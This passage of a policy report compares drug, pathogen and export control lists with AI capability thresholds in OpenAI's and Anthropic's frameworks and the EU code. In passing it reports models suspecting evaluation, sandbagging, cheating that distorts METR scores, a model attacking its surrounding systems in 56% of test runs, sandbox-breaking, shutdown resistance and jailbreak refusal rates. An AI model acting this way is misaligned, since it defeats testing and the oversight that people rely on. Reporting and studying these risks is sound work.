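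US officials loosened export controls on encryption because the controls no longer kept it from the people they feared, even though it could still do harm. Until the end of 1996, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. In January 2000, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time technical review. Intelligence agencies still worried that criminals and hostile states would use it. But foreign firms were selling similar products, and American companies were lobbying Congress for relief. In May 1999, a federal appeals panel had also ruled that requiring a license to export encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling was never final.

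American drug law has no equivalent ground for removal. DEA may take a drug off the schedules only because it does not meet the criteria for control, not because it is already widely available.

In the EU list that took effect on 20 November 2026, several industrial limits rose alongside the new controls on chips. According to the National Law Review, these changes came from the international export control groups:

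- The general limit for one class of industrial laser doubled from 1 to 2 kilowatts.
- Rechargeable battery cells need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350.
- Some lower-resolution converters, which turn analogue signals into digital ones, no longer need a licence just because they are fast.

The groups don't generally publish their reasons. Commercial progress most likely explains the laser and battery changes, since factories and car makers want more powerful versions of both. Loosening a common entry needs consensus, as tightening one does, but Russia has less reason to veto a loosening. European firms still can't assume they may sell these goods to Russia, because the EU's sanctions include a separate list.

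Exporters are well placed to ask for such changes because they can show with a data sheet that a limit is out of date and say how many sales it costs them.

### Expiry, review or petition

Three devices can make an agency reconsider an entry, and they differ mainly in what happens if it does nothing.

| Device | If the agency does nothing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The control ends | It lapses while the hazard remains |
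| Scheduled review | The control continues | The review runs late at no cost to the agency |
| Right to petition | The control continues | Nobody asks, or the agency takes years to answer |

An agency is under the most pressure when a listing has an expiry date. In September 2002 DEA used its emergency power to temporarily list two party drugs, BZP and TFMPP. When the orders were about to expire in March 2004, DEA made the listing of BZP permanent and removed TFMPP.

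But an expiry date can also take a dangerous drug off the list. On 29 May 1987, DEA made its controls on six relatives of fentanyl permanent, while its temporary control on another, beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, expired. DEA did not list that drug again until 8 January 1988, 224 days later. The Analogue Act, which Congress had passed the previous autumn, probably covered sales in the meantime, though prosecutors would have had to prove to a jury that the drug was similar to a controlled one. The temporary export entry for image-analysis software also expired, with less obvious harm.

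A scheduled review carries no such danger, and it gives people outside the agency a regular chance to object. *Brucella* researchers had that chance, though they waited almost five years for the result.

Petitions bring in evidence that officials would not look for, but they work best for companies such as Zogenix that can afford to gather it and wait. GAO found that DEA took almost eight years over one request for a religious exemption from the drug laws, and that DEA's guidance set no time limit for an answer. Such a request is narrower than a petition to remove a drug, but the 1972 cannabis petition suggests that delay is a more general problem.

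The choice between an expiry date and a petition with a deadline should depend on which mistake would be worse. An expiry date suits an emergency listing, which rests on little evidence and affects a drug with no lawful trade, but it does not suit the entry for smallpox. For permanent entries, a petition with a deadline seems better. Congress could, for example, have a drug come off the schedules automatically 90 days after HHS recommends removal, unless DEA publishes a legal reason to wait. Under that rule, fenfluramine would have left the schedules about 17 months sooner. The rule would not help remove a harmless compound that nobody wants to sell, so an agency would still need to review some entries without being asked.

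## What does listing cost legitimate research?

Scientists need permission to study Schedule I drugs and select agents, and getting it takes time and money. The burden depends heavily on how the law treats people who were already studying an item when officials listed it. Few people have measured this burden. The best-known study, of anthrax and Ebola research, found that scientists published more papers after the United States tightened its rules, but far fewer per dollar of funding.

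### What a laboratory must do

Once a compound enters Schedule I, a pharmacologist who already has it in her freezer generally needs a DEA registration that covers it. In a May 2026 rule on a synthetic cannabinoid, DEA applied the controls to anyone who uses the drug for research, teaching or chemical analysis, as well as to makers and importers. People who can't or won't register must give up their stock before the listing takes effect, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Schedules Four Ridiculous Synthetic Drug Names in Schedule I*, a summary of a similar rule. Those who register must follow the usual storage and record-keeping rules, take an inventory every two years and use official order forms to transfer the drug.

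To register, the pharmacologist traditionally had to submit a protocol for each study. DEA sent it to HHS, which judged her qualifications and the study's merits. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, DEA approved each protocol individually, even when FDA was already reviewing the same clinical trial. Many states also require their own permit.

DEA's regulations allow about 38 days to process a complete laboratory protocol: seven for DEA to forward it, 21 for HHS to review it and ten for DEA to act. But Nora Volkow, then director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. Incomplete applications and state permits may explain some of the delay, and researchers with the worst experiences are probably the most likely to report them.

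The registration fee is under $300 a year, so most of the burden is staff time, secure storage and delay. This affects small exploratory projects most. Sixty hours of paperwork would add 3% to a 2,000-hour project but double the work on a 60-hour one.

### What Congress changed in 2025

The HALT Fentanyl Act, which made the class ban on fentanyl's relatives permanent, also changed the research rules for every Schedule I drug.

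| Situation | Before July 2025 | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an eligible study | DEA had to approve the protocol | Research can start 30 days after a notice to DEA if the researcher is registered for Schedule I or II |
| Eligible study, no such registration | The same approval | DEA has 45 days to register the researcher or begin a refusal |
| Several sites | A registration for each main place of work | One registration if the same institution controls all the sites and they are in one city or county |
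| Colleagues at one institution | Often separate registrations | They can work under a colleague's registration unless DEA refuses within 30 days |
| Drug listed during a study | Work stopped until DEA approved an application | Work can continue if the researcher is already registered for another Schedule I drug and applies within 90 days |

Under the old rules, three investigators working in two buildings in the same city might have needed six registrations. They may now need only one, but the registered investigator must accept responsibility for what the others do with the drug.

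A study qualifies for the notice route if it uses a drug that FDA has cleared for human trials, or if the health, defence or veterans' department conducts or funds it. A laboratory study funded only by a university, a charity or a company does not qualify. Researchers may hold only the quantity stated in their notice, though they can send another notice to ask for more. Imports still need the usual permits, and state rules apply.

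The right to continue work on a newly listed drug is also narrow. Scientists registered only for Schedule II drugs, such as morphine, must stop until they have a new authorisation. So must scientists who have never needed a registration because they studied only unlisted substances, and the new listing probably affects them most.

DEA was slow to implement the reforms. Its six-month deadline for issuing rules passed in January 2026, although Congress had let it put them into effect before taking comments. *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide from the brain-health non-profit BrainFutures, reported on 9 February that DEA had published neither rules nor guidance. Researchers didn't know where to send their notices, or how much of a drug they could make under a provision that allows "small quantities".

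DEA did use one of the Act's reforms in May. According to PolicyRisk's *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical*, DEA's rule on the synthetic cannabinoid gave researchers already registered for another Schedule I drug 90 days to apply while they kept working. Ropes & Gray also warns that DEA could make some registrations harder, because another clause lets it set different procedures for particular drugs if it publishes those procedures.

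### The case of SR-17018

Laura Bohn, Thomas Bannister and a colleague invented SR-17018 while looking for a safer opioid painkiller. NIDA paid for much of the work. By July 2026 scientists had published 27 articles on it, including reviews, according to a formal objection that the Law Office of Robert T. Rush (2026) sent to DEA on behalf of Bohn and Bannister. Nobody had shown that it was safe or effective in people.

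On 1 July, DEA gave notice that it would use its emergency power to list SR-17018 with three other opioids of the orphine family. The most dangerous was cychlorphine, which DEA's toxicology programme had found in 49 deaths.

DEA had much less evidence on SR-17018 itself. Of 265 crime-laboratory reports on the four drugs, 225 concerned cychlorphine and two concerned SR-17018. A separate programme had found SR-17018 in several samples from the West Coast. DEA also cited online discussions. According to the lawyers, it read these as evidence that people took the compound to regain the full effect of other opioids. The lawyers pointed to a November 2025 report by a federally funded warning system, in which users described trying to stop taking fentanyl, heroin and other opioids.

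Bohn and Bannister argued that the statute requires an imminent hazard from "a substance", so deaths from cychlorphine could not justify listing SR-17018, a different drug. They asked DEA to drop SR-17018 from the order, or at least to wait 180 days while HHS assessed it. They also suggested an explicit research exemption, or controlling only commercial sale.

Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP), which campaigns against the war on drugs, reports in *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) that DEA published its order on 27 August with SR-17018 still included. The order came 57 days after the notice.

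The objection is strong on harm, because DEA identified no death from SR-17018. But the reports of people trying to quit other opioids also show that the compound was being taken outside the laboratory without any human trials. Animal studies that the lawyers cite found slowed breathing at high doses and some signs of addictive potential. If DEA had left SR-17018 unlisted, it would also have been an obvious replacement for sellers of cychlorphine. DEA relied on a similar concern when it listed the kratom relative MGM-16 before anyone was known to sell it.

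The effect on Bohn and Bannister's research is harder to judge. Their lawyers listed protocol approvals, registrations, security, new contracts and the loss of reference material, and said these could halt work by a small research community. The HALT Fentanyl Act should remove some of that burden, since NIDA is part of HHS and its grants qualify for the notice route. But Bohn works in Tampa and Bannister in Jupiter, at different universities on opposite sides of Florida, so a single registration can't cover them both. A company that wanted to license their patent would also need its own registration, and could use the notice route only if it had a clinical trial or federal funding.

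Waiting 180 days seems the better choice on this record. SR-17018 had only two laboratory reports, so DEA could have listed the other three drugs at once and returned to SR-17018 if reports rose. The emergency procedure gave DEA little reason to do this, because none of the three factors the agency must consider concerns the value of research.

Researchers have more say under the ordinary procedure. DEA used it in September 2026 to propose placing five hallucinogens in Schedule I, a week after FDA held a public hearing on psychedelic medicines (Gorsline, *DEA Moves To Ban Several Psychedelics*, 2026). SSDP, two early-career scientists and a drug developer asked for a formal hearing. According to their press release, *Scientists Launch Legal Challenge to DEA's Proposed Psychedelic Scheduling* (2026), one of the five is closely related to a possible treatment for postpartum depression and another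 has reached human trials.

One of those scientists, Benjamin Cummings, reports that one of the five compounds reduces inflammation and that another, a close relative, does not. Researchers often want to study small differences like this, but a regulator trying to stop successors to listed drugs has good reason to list both compounds.

### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

Better data are available for pathogen research. In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and colleagues (2010) studied papers published on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the two laws. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent.

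Research on both select agents, Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, grew after 2002, with more papers each year, more scientists writing them and more organisations working together. Work did not become concentrated in a few institutions that could afford to comply, although the researchers had expected it to. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax studies that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Authors also joined and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

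The largest change was in cost. Scientists published between a fifth and a half as many papers per million dollars of federal research money as before.

The regulations probably don't account for all of that drop. The anthrax letters led Congress to greatly increase biodefence funding, and some of the money went on laboratories, equipment and vaccine development, which produce few papers. Newly funded teams also take years to publish. *Klebsiella* research had no such boom, so comparing against it can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the rules. The study ended before the stricter Tier 1 rules, so it doesn't measure their effect. The later decision to drop *Brucella* species suggests that the rules could hold back useful work for years.

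The total number of anthrax papers rose because the government funded the research. Researchers studying an obscure opioid or hallucinogen have no comparable funding to cover the cost of compliance, so counts of anthrax papers may understate the harm listing does to their work.

### When an export entry covered security research

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections that also took data, changed data or made a program run instructions from outside.

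The states controlled the systems that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology", meaning technical information, for developing it, but not the software itself. They chose this wording so that people would not need a licence just because their phones were infected. But it created a different problem, because people who fix security flaws use the same techniques as people who exploit them.

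A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often sends the company code that demonstrates it. Under the 2013 entry, explaining how to build that code could require an export licence, as could exporting the tools that security firms use to test their customers' networks. Wassenaar controls don't apply to information in the public domain, so a researcher might have needed a licence to report a flaw privately to the company that could fix it, but not to publish it where anyone, including criminals, could read it.

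The EU applied the entry from the end of 2014. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule for comment on 20 May 2015. The rule would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and the department would generally have refused licences for tools that used flaws unknown to the software's maker. The department received almost 300 comments, many from security firms and researchers who said the rule would slow their response to attacks. Japan had already adopted the entry, and Ars Technica (2015) reported that HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that autumn because of it.

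The United States did not issue the rule, and instead asked the other Wassenaar states to change the text. In December 2017 they agreed three main amendments:

- The entry now covers tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, in place of tools that merely operate or communicate with it.
- The control on technology no longer applies to information that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
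- Products that only deliver basic software updates are exempt.

The Commerce Department put the amended entry into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It added a licence exception that lets companies export most of these items to most countries. The delay spared American researchers the flawed version, but it also left American spyware tools outside this entry. Italy made some use of the control in 2016, when it withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold spyware to governments.

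### Which remedies help researchers?

| Remedy | Example | Who benefits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Vulnerability reports since 2017; scientific use under Germany's drug law | Anyone doing the exempt activity | Sellers may claim it too |
| Transition right | The HALT Fentanyl Act's 90-day rule | People already doing the work | Doesn't help newcomers or most unregistered researchers |
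| Threshold | The limit for 7-OH in kratom products | People who handle trace amounts | Little help to a laboratory with a pure sample |
| Narrower wording | Britain's 2019 change to its cannabinoid definition | People whose items leave the list | Gives sellers more room for successors |

Narrowing an entry's wording helps researchers most, because they don't have to ask permission to work with items it no longer covers. This works for entries that cover families or use broad technical descriptions, where officials can often remove items they never meant to cover. It can't help with SR-17018, because an entry that names a single compound can't be narrowed further.

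For named drugs, an exemption covers more people than a transition right. Germany's exemption requires no permit, and the government has reported no problems with it. An American exemption for small quantities at recognised institutions would probably carry little risk of diversion. Even a small amount of a potent opioid could harm many people, so basic storage and record-keeping rules would still make sense for such drugs.

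The effect on research also depends on when a listing can be challenged or corrected. Software researchers could object to the draft American rule before it affected them, while researchers in Europe worked under the original text for about three years before the Wassenaar states corrected it. Bohn and Bannister had 30 days to object, and DEA could issue its order without answering them.

A small change to DEA's rules would help in such cases. The HALT Fentanyl Act leaves unclear whether a researcher can send DEA her notice before the drug enters Schedule I. If the rules allowed her to send it as soon as the agency announced an emergency listing, her 30-day wait would overlap with the 30-day public notice period. A federally funded scientist with a Schedule II registration could then keep working without a break, and DEA would not have to delay the listing.

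## Which of these designs could work for AI capabilities?

A controlled list for AI would name abilities, such as carrying out advanced cyberattacks or helping untrained people make biological weapons. Each entry would need a test for whether a model has the ability and a consequence if it does, such as restrictions on use like those on fentanyl, which doctors may prescribe but dealers may not sell.

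Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, already publish lists of this kind. Each entry is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability in a model that should trigger stricter safeguards. Anthropic calls this principle "if-then". Governments have also begun to name risks, but in terms that are harder to measure.

### The lists that exist

The European Union's list is the broadest. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, must always assess four risks in their most powerful models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must also look for other risks, which an appendix to the code describes only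 by broad type, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and reports to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. The AI Act gives the AI Office the job of encouraging revisions to the code.

California and New York define harms instead of abilities. California's law covers incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* restates this standard. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Only the state legislatures can change these definitions, but a harm standard rarely needs updating, because 50 deaths are equally serious whatever model helped to cause them. But nobody can test a model for deaths in advance, so developers still have to decide which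 abilities might lead to them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The framework bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and from continuing to develop a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a higher standard. It covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above California's minimum.

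Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers systems that could dramatically accelerate research.

| Ability or risk | EU code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy |
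|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Two levels | Two thresholds |
| Cyberattack | Named | Two levels | No threshold |
| Speeding up AI research | Not named separately | Two levels | One threshold |
| Loss of control or sabotage | Named | Under study | One threshold |
| Manipulation | Named | Removed in 2025 | No threshold |

AI companies can change their lists much faster than governments can. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. After the February 2026 rewrite, readers noticed that the policy's reference to doubling the rate of AI progress could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic clarified within 37 days that it meant faster progress, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). In May it revised the threshold for new biological weapons.

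Outsiders have little say in these changes. At OpenAI, senior staff can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department decides which are necessary, and a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee material changes. OpenAI must publish those changes within 30 days, but the procedure doesn't include public comment. Anthropic can also revise its own policy, although in April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

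In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which largely dated from 2023. OpenAI also dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports.

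### Can a test identify an ability?

Any competent laboratory with a pure sample for comparison should identify a drug correctly, but a model's test score depends much more on how the tester runs the model. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at 62.7% under a standard set-up and 99.9% under one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing long tasks.

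METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its estimate for one model was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. If an entry covered any model above 100 hours, the scoring rule alone would determine whether this model was on the list. Evans argued that export controls rest on the assumption that governments can define what they control, and that assumption is weaker for abilities than for machines.

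A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying the test set-up in the list entry and counting the highest score from several reasonable set-ups. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It also says its routine tests can help show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has.

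Tests also stop being useful. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks that exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that material from the test may have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess the model separately, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). During the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The evidence for its Critical rating in cybersecurity was strong because it did not depend on one score.

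Some models behave as if they can recognise a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were under evaluation than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI is studying a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse on a test than it could.

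The final decision often rests on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how experts graded biology reports that teams had written with Mythos 5.2's help. The experts estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but they scored none of the reports above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for new weapons. The blogger agreed, but objected that the company had not said what score would have changed its conclusion.

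Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A permanent pass mark would probably go out of date, but Anthropic could publish, before each round of testing, the results that would count as crossing the threshold.

The threshold for speeding up research leaves a lot of room for judgment. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. The threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and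 possibly threefold, so the evidence could support either answer. Given that evidence, thezvi found Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2 unconvincing.

A model's danger also depends on its behaviour, which training can change without reducing its abilities. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting flaws. One test, run without the models' usual safeguards, gave them a chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none. A list of abilities would rank Astra as the more dangerous model, so a regulator should also consider behaviour when deciding how strict the safeguards need to be.

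### How much models improve while officials decide

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows by a factor of 2^(m/4.7) over m months. The results below apply this formula to the procedures for drugs, pathogens and exports.

| Procedure | Time | Growth in task length |
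|---|---|---|
| Emergency order on three kratom-related opioids, from notice | 51 days | 1.3-fold |
| Median of five recent emergency drug orders, from notice | 91 days | 1.6-fold |
| Ordinary change to the Wassenaar export lists | 17 to 23 months | 12-fold to 30-fold |
| Two-year pathogen review, if on time | 24 months | 34-fold |
| The latest pathogen review | 58 months | about 5,200-fold |

If a model could handle one-hour tasks at the start, its successors would handle tasks of about 77 minutes after 51 days and 34 hours after two years. The last row assumes that the trend continues for almost five years, and nobody can know whether it will. Later models have already exceeded the February estimate. If the doubling time were four months, task length would grow 64-fold in two years but still only about 1.3-fold in 51 days. Uncertainty about the trend therefore matters much more for a slow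 procedure than for an emergency one.

Despite these figures, officials would not necessarily have to rewrite the list every few months, because a capability threshold can describe a level of ability that no model has reached yet. OpenAI's April 2025 framework included a Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which applied to Astra 16 months later without amendment. For AI, the delay that matters most is the time between a model crossing a threshold and somebody restricting that model.

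### Who would evade the list?

If a list entry names an ability, an AI developer can't avoid the entry by redesigning the model, the way drug makers redesign drugs. Developers would also want to keep many listed abilities because they have lawful uses. For example, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the flaw-finding results of the previous version, which helps the company repair its software.

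Developers have more reason to influence how others measure and classify their models. A lenient test or a late designation could keep a release on schedule, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. So far the companies have been more open than this incentive would suggest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company delayed parts of Astra's development before designating it Critical, and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, on the grounds that its new safeguards were sufficient, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Companies might be slower to report that a model had crossed a threshold if that meant losing months of sales.

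Users and rival developers are more like the people in the drug trade who evade controls. Some users try to get around a model's refusals with carefully worded requests. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, though other safeguards may stop some of the rest. Rivals can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

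Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, makes control much harder. Police can't recover every copy of a file the way they can seize a listed drug. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, or train it further to remove its refusals and add skills. This further training, called fine-tuning, can produce many successors that nobody has tested.

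The EU code reflects that limit. Signatories must protect a model's weights only until they publish or delete them, and they don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Guarding a model makes little sense when anyone can download a better one, and a similar argument was made for loosening American encryption controls in 2000. But if a developer publishes the weights of a very dangerous model, signatories no longer have to protect any weaker one.

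### Early warning and emergency listing

Incident reporting would transfer easily. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories to the EU code must report within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days if there has been a serious cybersecurity breach. EU drug law has no equivalent deadline.

European drug agencies also learn from independent laboratories, but an AI developer may be the only one able to test a model it hasn't released. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic told investors it did not always recognise immediately when its development was speeding up and might miss this in future. Outside bodies, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. A reliable warning system would need to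 give such testers a legal right of access to models, including those a company uses only internally.

OpenAI also keeps a watch list, much as the EU's drugs agency monitors new substances. Its research categories cover dangers such as models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, which OpenAI does not yet track as closely because they don't meet all five of its criteria. To qualify for a threshold, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable could keep a serious danger off the main list because nobody has devised a good test for it.

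Emergency listing suits AI better than it suits drugs if the developer still controls access to the model. The DEA can't recall powder that dealers have already sold, but a company can restrict a hosted model within hours. In early August 2026, OpenAI said preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened its controls at once and confirmed the rating 25 days later. OpenAI has also treated earlier models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

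A public regulator could adopt the same standard and give its order an expiry date, such as 90 days, to force a proper decision. The regulator would need the power to act on its own evidence, because in the Astra case OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model and judged the safeguards. Such an order would achieve little once the model's weights were public.

### Families and similarity clauses

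Family definitions of drugs rely on chemical structure, but nobody can yet read a model's weights and reliably list what it can do. Legislators in California and the EU therefore use training compute as a stand-in, and their rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers can calculate their training compute before a model exists, which gives them better notice than any test of ability.

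But computing power is a rough guide to danger. A large model might be poor at biology, while a small one trained on a rival model's answers might be good at it. OpenAI notes that newer training methods can produce abilities with less training than before. The computing threshold should therefore determine which models developers have to test, and the test results should determine the restrictions. A control defined by a program's features has similar weaknesses, as the American export entry 0D521 showed, because a developer could escape it by removing one feature.

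Another kind of family would cover every model derived from a listed one. This would include fine-tuned successors, which may share most of their weights with the original. Investigators could often show the connection by comparing the files. But the rule would also restrict harmless versions, such as a small model a hospital had adapted to summarise notes, so it would need a quick way to exempt them.

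A similarity clause like the Analogue Act's would be a poor basis for criminal charges. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that two models had substantially similar abilities, and experts could produce very different scores by changing the test set-up. The clause could still work as a reason to test, since a mistake would then cause a delay rather than a prison sentence. If a new model matched a listed one on a standard set of tasks, its developer would have to apply the same safeguards until fuller testing showed they were unnecessary.

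### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release is the only one of these designs that can reliably stop dangerous weights from spreading, because the review happens before anyone has a copy. But New Zealand's experience shows that such a law can fail if legislators don't first settle what makers may use as evidence.

AI also lacks an agreed standard for judging safety. Anthropic argues that, in the long term, it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether their arguments are good enough. It also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A regulator that started taking applications today would have to improvise its standard, and might approve too much or nothing at all.

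Unlike New Zealand's regulator, AI regulators could weigh a product's benefits against its risks. They would also deal with a small number of well-funded applicants. A sensible first step would be to require approval only for publishing the weights of models that have reached a threshold, since publication can't be undone. Hosted models could go on sale after the developer files a report, as the EU code already provides.

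Approval at release would miss dangers from a company's internal use of its AI systems. Anthropic's sabotage threshold mainly covers systems used heavily inside AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained. Any approval rule would need a separate check on internal use.

### Review dates and joint lists

Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. At the rate the UK institute gave in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year. A fixed schedule alone is therefore a poor way to decide when to test. Developers should also test before each major release and after any change that adds substantial ability. OpenAI's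 framework allows for lighter tests at such points.

A review at fixed intervals makes more sense for the list, because the thresholds change less often than the models. OpenAI reviews its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months. As with the American pathogen list, a legal deadline would need to cover finishing the review, not just starting it.

Joint lists matter because a developer that adopts safeguards alone may lose ground to one that does not. In its February 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic stopped promising to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates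 risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

The argument is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer followed it, one careless release could loosen everybody's rules. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only if competitors make similar ones, which would help if somebody could verify them. A common legal list would be firmer than such commitments. The Wassenaar experience suggests starting with the few countries whose companies build the most capable models, without giving each country a veto. Such a group would still struggle if a developer elsewhere published comparable weights, because the weights would be available in every country at once.

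### Taking an ability off the list

A list of controlled AI capabilities could fill up with ones that no longer add much danger. Export officials raise performance limits when ordinary products reach them, but applying that rule to AI would be risky because each release of a dangerous model would make the next one look ordinary. The threshold would rise without anyone deciding that the harm had become acceptable.

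OpenAI and Anthropic partly avoid this by comparing models with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed comparison keeps a threshold from loosening automatically, but regulators would still need to ask whether society had developed better defences, such as vaccines or more secure software.

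A company can easily drop an entry, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it took persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, the main removal so far. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In OpenAI's view, the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The company said it would deal with persuasion through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

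In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's reason for removing persuasion unconvincing, because the old Critical threshold had described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on it, an ability that could plausibly cause severe harm. OpenAI did not have to obtain an outside evaluation before removing the entry, whereas the DEA must obtain one before removing a drug.

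OpenAI still has to consider manipulation because the EU code lists it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes the risk but sets no levels for it, and describes the company's approach as exploratory. The public list therefore kept manipulation under consideration but did not produce a working threshold.

### Access for researchers

A list can restrict a model's dangerous uses while still letting researchers use the model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is widely available and blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations can apply to use it through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. When Fable blocks a request in either field, an older model answers instead, so a biologist without special access still gets some help.

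This is more flexible than a Schedule I registration. Anthropic can also correct an overly broad restriction quickly. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. The company says its protections are as robust as before, but outsiders would need to test this, since a looser filter could also reduce complaints.

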